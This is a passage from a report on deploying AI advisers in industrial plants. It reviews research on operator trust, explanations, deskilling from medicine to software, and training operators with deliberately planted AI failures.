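If an AI makes no visible mistakes in its first months, operators have little reason to keep checking it, and the company may give it more authority because of that record. When it does make a mistake, some operators will probably act on it. Others may then reject the AI altogether because, according to Lee and See, people who expect automation to be perfect can stop using it when they find it isn't.

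Shadow mode can cause this problem by accident. Engineers find and correct the AI's early errors before operators receive any advice, so operators miss the period when it is least reliable. They can study the log of those errors in training, but they are less likely to remember a wrong forecast they read about than one they almost acted on.

A poor start can also do lasting damage to trust. Lee and See cite research in which automation that was unreliable at first earned less trust and less use even after it had improved. Trust held up better when automation started out reliable and then got worse. Operators who ignore a system don't notice when it improves. This is less of a problem with advice than with closed-loop control, because operators can see whether a forecast comes true without acting on it, but they can't judge a controller they have switched off. This is a good reason to have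 an advice stage before letting the AI act.

Operators can take too long to regain trust through experience when events are rare. In the experiment, 20 correct diagnoses took two hours. If steam-pressure dips come once in 1,000 hours, 20 correct warnings would take more than two years, and an operator in one of five crews would be on shift for only about four of them. Operators may need fewer than 20, since that number comes from a single experiment, but a company with rare events can't rely on normal work to restore trust after a bad start. It could replay recorded events on a simulator, so that every operator sees the improved system handle them.

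Operators' trust depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as the number. In studies Lee and See describe, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. An adviser that always fails after a change of feed may therefore be a better first version than one that fails slightly less often but at random. Operators can learn to ignore it for an hour after each change, and engineers can program it to give no advice during that time.

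Operators can keep trusting one function after another fails. Lee and See report experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. TotalEnergies' decision to drop the drum forecasts at Port Arthur may likewise not have reduced operators' trust in the steam warnings. This probably depends on the display, since operators may find it harder to judge each function separately if every message appears under the same product name in the same corner of the screen.

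### When an update makes experience out of date

Trust takes time to catch up with a change in performance. Lee and See describe an analysis in which trust adjusted along an exponential curve. In its simplest form, trust *t* weeks after a lasting change is:

*T*(*t*) = *T*_new + (*T*_old − *T*_new) × *e*^(−*t*/*τ*)

*T*_old is trust before the change, *T*_new is the level at which it eventually settles, and *τ* sets how quickly it changes. For example, an update might make an AI worse, so that trust should fall from 9 to 5 on a ten-point scale. If *τ* is four weeks, operators' trust would still be about 6.5 after a month. Until it falls to 5, they may rely on the AI too much. If they don't notice the new errors, their trust might never fall.

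An update that improves the AI can also lead to more errors overall, if the operator keeps checking for the old version's mistakes. This is only an argument, because none of the experiments described here changed the aid partway through. Suppose Ana has learned that the AI misses cracks near the edge of a part. She catches 30 of its 50 wrong verdicts and needlessly overrules 10 right ones, which leaves 30 errors. An update then fixes the edge cracks, and the AI makes only 30 errors, all in other places. Ana keeps looking at the edges, so she catches only 3 of the 30 and still needlessly overrules 10 right verdicts, which leaves 37 errors.

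Ana now judges 970 − 10 + 3 = 963 parts correctly. The AI's accuracy alone has risen from 95 to 97 percent, but the accuracy of Ana and the AI together has fallen from 97 to 96.3 percent because her knowledge of it is out of date. She has suddenly lost part of the habituation effect, the benefit of her long experience with the AI.

Telling Ana that the new version is more accurate would not help her much, because she needs to know where it makes errors now. Engineers who run both versions on the same recorded parts will already have a list of cases where the two disagree, and they could show her these cases before the update goes live. The company could then repeat the test with deliberately wrong verdicts. If it can't repeat the test for every small update, it should at least do so when the two versions disagree on more than a few cases.

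### Whether explanations help

Seeing why an AI reached a verdict might help operators tell whether it is right. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested this in 2021 at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. Forty-eight workers, with nearly 14 years of experience on average, each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, a colored overlay marking where the AI suspected a defect.

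| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of defective boards rejected and the share of sound boards approved, so the more numerous sound boards do not dominate the result. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without heatmaps, so the improvement did not slow them down.

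The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on five of the 200 images, with two missed defects and three false alarms. The average worker without heatmaps caught about four of these errors but also overruled about 13 correct verdicts, and so did worse than the AI alone. The average worker with heatmaps caught nearly all five errors and overruled only about three correct verdicts. Most of the benefit therefore came from workers overruling fewer correct verdicts. The evidence that heatmaps helped workers catch the AI's mistakes is much weaker, because it comes from just five images.

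Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment in medicine, with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent. Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1 percent of the AI's correct verdicts, compared with 72.4 percent for those without, but they overruled 50.8 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7 percent. They seem to have followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong, although here too it made only five errors. One possible reason the factory result differed is that a worker can see whether a component is missing at the marked spot, while a radiologist may still be unsure what a marked shadow is.

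Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, also tested the effect of wrong explanations, using a simulated chocolate factory. In the second of two laboratory experiments, 30 participants from a university pool saw images of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was fractured. Before each image, a simulated AI announced whether it had found a fault. In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. In one image out of ten, the AI correctly announced a fault but the box marked an intact bar.

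Correctly placing the box reduced errors from 32.7 to 1.9 percent, while misplacing it raised them from 29.3 to 54.1 percent. Eye tracking showed that errors rose because participants with a misplaced box searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6, and looked at the real fault in 54 percent of images instead of 75 percent. The first experiment, which used mostly easier faults, found smaller effects in the same directions.

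Many of these participants apparently checked the box, saw an intact bar and concluded that the AI was wrong. The AI had correctly classified the mould as faulty, so participants who accepted its classification blindly would have answered correctly, and these participants did not. Behavior varied widely, and a few participants searched the whole mould thoroughly even with a box on the screen.

Boxes still roughly halved the overall error rate, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent, because most were in the right place. But the extra errors occurred on defects that the AI marked badly. If a real model always marked the wrong spot for one rare kind of crack, inspectors might miss more of those cracks than they would without marks, even as the factory's overall error rate fell. A company that uses such marks should report results separately for each kind of defect and include some misplaced marks in its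 tests.

The Siemens and chocolate results are compatible. The Siemens workers were experienced and had about ten seconds per image, with an AI that was rarely wrong. In the chocolate experiment, Müller and colleagues deliberately misplaced boxes, and their participants were new to the task and had half as much time. In both experiments, the explanation mainly showed people where to look. Neither experiment shows that people understood the AI's reasons, or that a written justification for a new set point would help an operator in the same way.

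### Whether trust is the right target

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, doubt that calibrated trust should be the general aim. They accept it for well-defined problems, in which people know the options and can establish which answer was right, but argue that researchers have extended it to other problems without examining whether it still fits.

Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker's trust was justified, since the AI was right about the distance. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced, and these options don't come up when the hiker is only deciding how far to trust the AI. Benk and Sokol want AI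 systems to help people work out their goals and how to decide, as well as what to choose.

This objection hardly affects the inspection of castings or circuit boards, because somebody can find out whether a part is within specification. An unfamiliar plant upset is more like the hike. Suppose steam pressure is falling and the AI recommends cutting off three units. Those may be the best three to cut off, but it may matter more to decide whether to shut the whole plant down in an orderly way while there is still time. An operator who is busy deciding whether to believe the recommendation may never consider that. Afterward, nobody can say for certain what would have happened otherwise, so the company can't simply score the operator's reliance as right or wrong.

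Benk and Sokol offer no experiment showing that people decide better with the help they propose. They also concede that it is hard to judge a decision by how someone reached it, because most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. But a plant can apply part of their argument without new technology. For tasks with clear answers, it can keep the tests that deliberately give operators right and wrong advice. For upsets, an experienced instructor can watch operators on a simulator and note which options they considered before they followed or rejected the AI's advice.

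## Deskilling: skills lost, never learned, or gained from the AI

An operator who follows all of the AI's correct advice and rejects all of its wrong advice can still lose skill, because accepting a correct diagnosis means not having to work it out from the readings. Checking the advice gives some practice, but probably less than diagnosing the fault unaided, and checks find errors less often as the AI improves.

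### Four kinds of change

People use "deskilling" for four changes that need different tests. Suppose a refinery has used an AI for three years to forecast and explain drops in steam pressure.

Suppose a veteran operator who could once tell a failing boiler from a faulty sensor in two minutes now needs ten. This is deskilling in the strict sense, and the company can detect it by repeating a test the veteran took before the AI arrived. A colleague who joined last year may never have learned to tell the two faults apart, which is called never-skilling. She has no earlier score, so the company can detect this only by comparing her with people who trained without the AI.

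Another operator has learned from the AI to diagnose boiler faults too often, and he does it even when the AI is off. The AI makes this mistake because most of its training records come from a winter when the boilers kept failing. Some medical writers call learning an AI's errors mis-skilling, and *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* lists it with deskilling and never-skilling as a risk for clinicians who rely on AI before they have mastered the basics. The operator's overall test score may look normal, so the company has to check whether he makes the AI's typical mistakes.

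The company may also redesign the job to require less skill. It might take diagnosis out of the job description, shorten the training and lower the pay. Current operators' test scores don't change, but each time a veteran retires, the site loses someone who can diagnose a boiler. A redesign can also cause the other losses. *Ontological deskilling* describes one family of accounts in medicine as substitution followed by atrophy: clinicians move from doing a task to supervising a machine that does it, and no longer get the repetition and correction that kept them good at it.

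### When a lost skill matters

Some skills are no longer needed. For example, operators might once have calculated by hand how much steam a column needs for a new feed. If the ordinary controllers keep the column safe without that calculation, and an engineer can do it the next morning, the company loses little when operators forget how. This is still deskilling, but it isn't worth paying to prevent. A reasonable way to decide whether a skill is still needed is to check whether the plant's emergency plan depends on somebody on shift having it.

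A crew that performs better with the AI but worse without it is a harder case. In the castings example, long-time users found 90 defects per 100 with the AI and 74 without it, while inspectors who had never had it found 80. If the AI is out of service 1 percent of the time, the factory catches 6 fewer defects per 100 during outages and 10 more the rest of the time. The loss would outweigh the gain only if a defect missed during an outage did more than 165 times as much harm as one missed at another time.

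This is implausible for castings, since a cracked part is equally dangerous whenever it leaves the factory. It is more plausible in a control room. An AI is more likely to fail in conditions it has rarely seen, which is also when a wrong diagnosis can shut down a unit or injure someone. The inspectors and the control-room crew may have lost the same amount of skill, but only the crew's loss would be a good reason to change the rollout.

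### Colonoscopy: a drop within three months

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the inside of the bowel with a camera. The task is fairly similar to industrial visual inspection, since the doctor looks for small defects in a moving image and the AI marks suspicious areas on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centers introduced an AI detector in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-off days in the three months after, excluding the first 100 procedures at each center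 after it arrived. Their main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Before the AI arrived | Afterward, AI off | Afterward, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The drop of 6 percentage points on AI-off days is larger than chance would easily explain, with a 95 percent range from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study of deskilling is observational, because it compares the months before the AI was introduced with the months after, and nobody randomized that comparison. The centers were taking part in a randomized trial, but the trial only assigned dates to AI or no AI once the system was in place.

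Detection was 2.9 percentage points higher on AI-on days than on AI-off days, but even with the AI on, it was 3.1 points lower than in the months before the AI was introduced. Comparing only AI-on and AI-off days would miss this decline. The doctors may have lost skill, with the AI making up about half of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection on both AI-on and AI-off days.

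A change in the patients may explain the drop in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The median age of the patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was at least 60. But using only two age groups is a coarse adjustment, and the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

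The centers also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what they find. She also says it is unclear whether everyone in the later group examined without AI had been randomized to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

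Another objection concerns advanced adenomas, the more dangerous growths. Doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. This evidence is not decisive, because such growths are rare and the rate could plausibly have risen or fallen by up to about half.

The size of the drop varied a lot between centers. Detection fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent at the center with the highest initial rate, but only from 21.7 to 20.9 percent at the center with the lowest. The best doctors may have had the most skill to lose, but detection rates also tend to fall back toward the average after an unusually good three months.

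van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the drop but call it skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, doctors practice that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what a growth is. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. The study can't test their idea, since it has no measure of those other skills. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their own study as a source of hypotheses to be tested in proper trials.

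### The 2026 follow-ups

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI detector, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. (Polyps include adenomas and other growths.)

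| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had clearly changed between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That could explain the difference from the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

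That is possible, but the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors, who may have mostly ignored it and so had little reason to lose skill. The range of statistical uncertainty for this group also includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors' first and last phases were on average 17 months apart. They might have improved more in that time without the AI, and the trial had no comparison group of inexperienced doctors working without it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

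A longer study followed 53 doctors over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Doctors could have improved for many reasons over three years, but a large, lasting loss like the one in Poland should have been visible.

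Some evidence suggests that trainees may gain skill from working with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with an AI detector and three who had trained without one. In each doctor's first 1,000 unsupervised colonoscopies, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also appeared to look for about a minute longer, perhaps because frequent alerts had made them more thorough, although many of the times were missing. The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so even if the training made no difference, the three best doctors would all be in the AI group one time in 20 by chance.

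In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees who practiced stitching kidney wounds while an AI showed them an expert's movements still outperformed a comparison group when the guidance was off. Like Orzeszko's result, this is evidence that training with AI doesn't necessarily lead to never-skilling.

Some experts do report losing skill even when their results don't show it. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 staff at a hospital group where an AI drafted radiation treatment plans. Planning became 15 percent faster and the plans improved by the usual measures. Yet after some months one specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The researchers never tested anyone without the AI, so it is unknown whether the specialists' ability had declined, or by how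 much.

### What fades in pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer, though mostly with conventional autopilots and flight computers. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2014 study by Casner and co-authors showed that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact, but that their minds wander more and they get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

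Bainbridge expected manual control skills to fade. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and his co-authors also cite aviation research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual skills. The two findings are compatible if manual skills decline somewhat and thinking skills decline more, but the relative decline may well depend on how often a pilot still flies by hand.

AI decision support does much of the noticing and diagnosing but leaves the operator to open the valves. If control rooms follow the pattern Casner found, operators will get less practice in the skills that fade sooner, because hands-on skills last longest without practice.

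### Learning less with help

In the best-known experiment on never-skilling in software, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. In a quiz afterward, those who had used AI scored about 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of such studies. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) notes that using AI didn't save much time either. Developers who asked the AI to explain concepts learned more than those who had it write the code, but the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

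Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles to study learning. Their 124 participants put six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked alone at first. During the next 20 minutes, two of three randomly assigned groups could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI place one object, which it always did correctly. Then everyone worked alone again.

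| | Increase in correct objects per minute, first to last phase | Time per puzzle in last phase |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| More expensive help | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheaper help | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

All three groups improved and were equally accurate at the end, but the group with cheap help was slower. The evidence for this final difference in speed is fairly strong, while the difference in improvement could easily be chance. Many participants never asked for help, which would dilute any effect.

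The AI in this experiment was always right, so any harm came from skipping the work rather than from following bad advice. Participants who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help, or who never asked, improved more. Once Wu and colleagues controlled for this and for initial ability, the number of requests made no clear difference. Predicting how AI users would do alone from their performance during the AI phase gave estimates that were too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute. A manager who judges a new operator's readiness by results with the AI would overestimate it in the same way.

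In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to keep people thinking without taking the AI away. The 704 participants practiced fractions with an AI assistant that gave general guidance by default and a full answer only on request. Some participants received feedback between problems on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. Some earned points for independence, with a correct answer worth 10 points if they had used no AI or only general guidance, but 1 point if they had requested the full answer.

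The feedback roughly halved the odds that participants asked for full answers, and it raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about 50 percent. Someone who would otherwise have solved 60 percent of the problems would solve about 69 percent. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. The result is promising for a cheap measure, but a plant would have to adapt it. Operators don't usually request a steam-pressure warning, and it often includes the diagnosis, so the designers would first have to hide the diagnosis until the operator asked for it. That is sensible only when there is time.

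These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and people who have just lost a helpful tool may do badly because they are annoyed. Riva and colleagues raise this possibility about experiments with 1,222 people. In those experiments, about ten minutes of AI help, too short a time for anyone to forget how to do arithmetic, caused participants to solve fewer problems and give up more often after losing it.

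### People who learned from the AI

The strongest evidence that people can gain skill from an AI at work comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Riva and colleagues report that the agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The least skilled and experienced agents resolved 30 percent more, while the most skilled became only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

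Agents kept part of their gains during outages of the AI assistant, which suggests that using it had improved their own skills. If it had mainly eroded those skills, the agents should have performed worse than they did before they had the assistant. Outages are a useful test because people are doing their normal work and have had no chance to prepare. But outages provide little evidence of how long the gain lasts, and the most skilled agents, who had less to learn, could have lost skill even though agents gained on average.

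The company's AI had learned from text written by its top performers, so a new agent who used it saw how an expert would handle the problem. Support agents also handle similar problems repeatedly, so they have many chances to copy what worked. Similarly, the refinery's own experts checked the alarm guidance at Port Arthur, but operators have few chances to learn from guidance on alarms that rarely occur.

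Novices who gain the most while using AI don't always keep those gains without it. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafts most. On a later task without AI, the gains were concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed none on average. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to recognize what was worth learning. How much an operator improves with the AI is therefore a poor guide to how much he or she will retain.

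In another experiment in the same review, ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' scores on tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain lasted at least a week. The gain was larger for students who had the AI explain concepts than for those who had it write for them. An AI tutor designed around active learning taught 194 physics students more, in less time, than a good classroom lesson.

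Research on calculators also gives some grounds for optimism, but it may be a poor guide to the effects of an AI that diagnoses a fault and proposes the response. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Those students still had to decide what to calculate, whereas such an AI leaves much less for the user to work out.

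### How far this carries over to plants

There is very little direct evidence from plants. None of the experiments described above tested people who run industrial equipment, and the published accounts of Port Arthur, Ruwais and TenneT include no tests of operators before and after the AI arrived. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, and more than 60 percent expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. The survey shows that business leaders are concerned, but they rarely see their staff work without AI, and the questions were not specific to plants.

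The colonoscopy evidence is probably the best guide for visual inspection, and it suggests that inspectors might lose skill within a few months, though this is unproven. Inspectors make far more decisions than doctors and often get quicker feedback, so they might lose skill more slowly or regain it faster. Control-room work is more like flying. Operators have to work out what is wrong under pressure, and serious upsets are so rare that each one the AI handles removes a larger share of their practice. The customer-support result applies best to frequent tasks in which operators soon find out whether the advice worked, such as adjusting a set point during steady running.

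### When it pays to keep people in practice

A company that knows its operators are losing skill may still decide not to prevent it. Singh and colleagues modelled this decision mathematically. In their model, a company has an AI that outperforms a worker but sometimes fails, and the company decides how much to involve the worker. Involving the worker more reduces current output but makes the worker a more skilled fallback later.

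Let *α* be the share of tasks the AI gets right when it works, *s* the share the worker gets right alone, and *π* the probability that the AI fails. The company chooses the worker's involvement, *h*, from 0 to 1. When the AI works, the share of tasks done correctly is:

*α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*)

*δ* sets how strongly the worker affects the result. If the AI gets 90 percent right, the worker gets 60 percent right and *δ* is 0.05, the worker's full involvement lowers the result from 90 to 88.5 percent. When the AI fails, the worker does the task alone and the result is *s*.

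The worker's skill in the next period is:

*s*_next = *s* + (1 − *π*)[*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*](*α* − *s*)

The constant *γ* sets how quickly skill fades when the AI does the work, and *φ* how quickly involvement builds it. Skill stays level when the part in square brackets is zero, so the involvement needed to maintain it is:

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Singh and colleagues use *γ* = 0.3 and *φ* = 0.5 in their examples. With these values, workers need 57 percent involvement to maintain their skills if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time, and 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. Workers therefore need to be more involved as the AI becomes more reliable. This result depends on the assumption that people learn best with an AI that mostly works but sometimes fails, so that they have to work without it.

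Whether the company will pay for that involvement depends on how often it will need the skill. If the failure rate stays the same and wages are ignored, involvement pays when:

*βπ*(*φπ* + *γ*) > *δ*

The left side is the value of the extra skill when the AI fails in the next period, discounted by *β*. The right side is the output lost now. With *β* = 0.95 and the other values above, the AI has to fail at least 14 percent of the time for practice to be worth the lost output. Higher wages for more skilled workers would raise that threshold. These constants are illustrative, not measured, but they show how workers can lose a fallback skill under a budget that looks sensible.

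In the model, a task done correctly during a failure is worth the same as any other, but a correct decision in a refinery upset may be worth far more than one during steady running. If it were worth ten times as much, the threshold would fall from 14 percent to under 2 percent. A company that leaves the cost of accidents out of its calculation will therefore pay for too little practice.

In the model, who gets the practice depends on whether workers can leave. If they can't, the company involves its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and their wages rise least as they improve. If they can, some of the benefit of their improved skill goes to their next employer. If workers also give little thought to what a job teaches them, companies invest less in their skill than they otherwise would.

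But if workers do care, a job that builds skill helps attract them. Companies have the strongest reason to offer such jobs to people whose skill is already close to the AI's, because involving them reduces output less and extra skill raises their future wages more. Competition for staff can therefore lead companies to give practice to the most skilled workers below the AI's level instead of to novices. That would be bad for new operators, who are most at risk of never learning the skills.

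The model assumes that workers can take all their skills to another employer, so how much of this applies to operators depends on what they know. Someone who can diagnose a distillation column could do so at another refinery, but knowing that a particular valve sticks in cold weather is useful at only one site. A company keeps more of the benefit of such local knowledge, so it has more reason to pay for it.

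### What staging could change

Staging can change who keeps practicing, and for how long. But a slow move from advice to closed loop mostly prolongs operators' practice in carrying out changes, because they hand over much of the diagnosis as soon as the advice stage begins. If Casner's findings apply in control rooms, diagnosis is also the skill they would lose first, so a company can't assume its operators' skills are safe just because the AI still only gives advice.

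Staging by user may help new operators more. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that require people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access, or to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI. These rules address never-skilling directly, but their effect on operators has not yet been tested.

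Before a new operator gets the AI, it is better to require a minimum number of unaided cases than a minimum number of months. In six months, an operator on one of five crews is on shift for nearly 900 hours. That is enough for hundreds of unaided set-point decisions, but if steam pressure dips once every 1,000 hours, the operator will see fewer than one dip on average. Delaying the AI by six months would teach a new operator almost nothing about dips, so the company would have to supply those cases on a simulator.

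If the Polish result reflects a real loss of skill, a company with a six-month advice stage shouldn't wait until the end to test operators without the AI, because detection in the Polish study fell within about three months. If the Norwegian explanation is right and the loss fades once people stop using the AI, a company that finds a problem late can still correct it by moving back a stage.

When crews receive the AI one after another, those still waiting continue to practice their skills. A longer schedule delays the loss of that practice but doesn't prevent it. Permanently leaving some work to operators, such as start-ups or running one unit by hand, would keep them in practice after the rollout.

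## Training: practice with AI failures and refreshers of manual skill

New operators won't see enough rare upsets on the job to learn from, even if the company has them work without the AI first, so training has to supply those cases. The software is probably the part operators would pick up fastest without help, but a company may be tempted to spend most of the training time on it because it is new and the vendor's instructor knows it well.

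### Using the AI, doubting it and doing without it

An operator on the distillation column has to learn where the adviser's hourly proposal appears, what the predicted impurity means, and how to accept, change or reject a new temperature target. An instructor can teach this in an afternoon and check it by watching the operator. The operator also has to recognize a wrong proposal and remain able to run the column with the adviser off. The gate tests measure these last two abilities.

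Operators who see a proposal every hour soon become good at using the adviser, but they get less practice at running the column alone. They can practice recognizing wrong proposals only if they receive some, and an accurate adviser may produce very few.

### Errors that operators never see

Suppose each recommendation has the same small chance *p* of being wrong. The chance that an operator sees *n* recommendations without a single error is:

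(1 − *p*)^*n*

| How often the AI errs | Chance of seeing no error in 400 recommendations | Recommendations needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 | 0.03% | 149 |
| Once in 200 | 13% | 598 |
| Once in 1,000 | 67% | 2,995 |

The adviser makes 24 proposals a day, and an operator on one of five crews is on shift for about five of them on average, so seeing 400 takes nearly three months. If the adviser errs once in 1,000 proposals, two-thirds of operators will not encounter an error in that time, and each operator would need about 20 months to have a 95 percent chance of encountering one. Operators on the same crew see the same proposals, so after three months about three of the five crews would have nobody who had seen the adviser fail.

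The formula assumes that errors occur independently. An adviser that misreads a new feed will probably be wrong for several hours in a row, so even more operators will have no experience of its errors. If the same number of errors came in runs of five, about 92 percent of operators would see none in 400 proposals.

Operators can also see an error without noticing it. An operator who accepts a slightly wrong temperature may never find out, because the product stays within specification. During normal work, others may learn of the error from a bad batch.

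### Planting failures in training

Instructors can avoid this wait by making the AI fail on purpose in an exercise. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this on the simulated spacecraft life-support system that Manzey and colleagues also used in their later experiments. The system's automated aid, which was not a trained AI model, raised an alarm when something failed, named the fault and suggested a repair.

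The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and analyzed the results of 23. The students first learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they practiced with the aid on ten faults, after being warned that it could fail and told to cross-check it. For half the students the aid caught all ten faults, and for the rest it raised no alarm for two. Everyone wrote down the faults they found, and the experimenter went through these records with them after each 20-minute block, so anyone who had overlooked a fault the aid missed would learn of it.

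A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and one later fault, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
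| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Judging by the percentages, about 8 of the 10 students who had only been warned overlooked the first missed alarm, compared with 2 of the 11 who had experienced missed alarms before. The groups were tiny, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. By the second missed alarm the gap had almost disappeared, apparently because one failure during the test had taught the warned students what the others had learned in training. In a plant, that first failure might be a drop in steam pressure that sets off no alarm, and most of a crew with no experience of missed alarms might overlook it.

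Practice with missed alarms did not protect students from accepting the wrong diagnosis. Both groups had opened only about 60 percent of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, and nearly three-quarters of the students accepted the wrong one. By contrast, Bahner and colleagues' summary of an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, also with 24 participants, reports that trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but monitored the system no more than other trainees while the aid reported nothing wrong.

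People seem to learn which function of a system is unreliable without becoming warier of the system as a whole. Trainers therefore have to simulate each important kind of failure separately. The steam-pressure AI could miss a dip, forecast one that doesn't happen, name the wrong cause or list the wrong equipment to cut off, so its operators would need practice with at least these four.

Relying on operators to encounter each kind of error at work is even less promising than the table of unseen errors suggests. If an AI makes an average of one error per 200 recommendations, and its errors are of two equally common kinds, only about 40 percent of operators will have seen both kinds after 400 recommendations.

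Instructors also have to decide how many failures to plant. The aid in the experiment missed two faults out of ten in training, whereas a real AI might err one time in 200. Operators who expect the training error rate at work might reject a lot of good advice. It seems sensible to tell them the real rate and that the exercise contains far more errors than usual, and to count how often they reject correct recommendations as well as how often they catch wrong ones. No experiment described here tested how many planted failures are best.

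### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey also worked on both experiments above, in which training changed how people used the aid, but those results conflict with the review less than they appear to.

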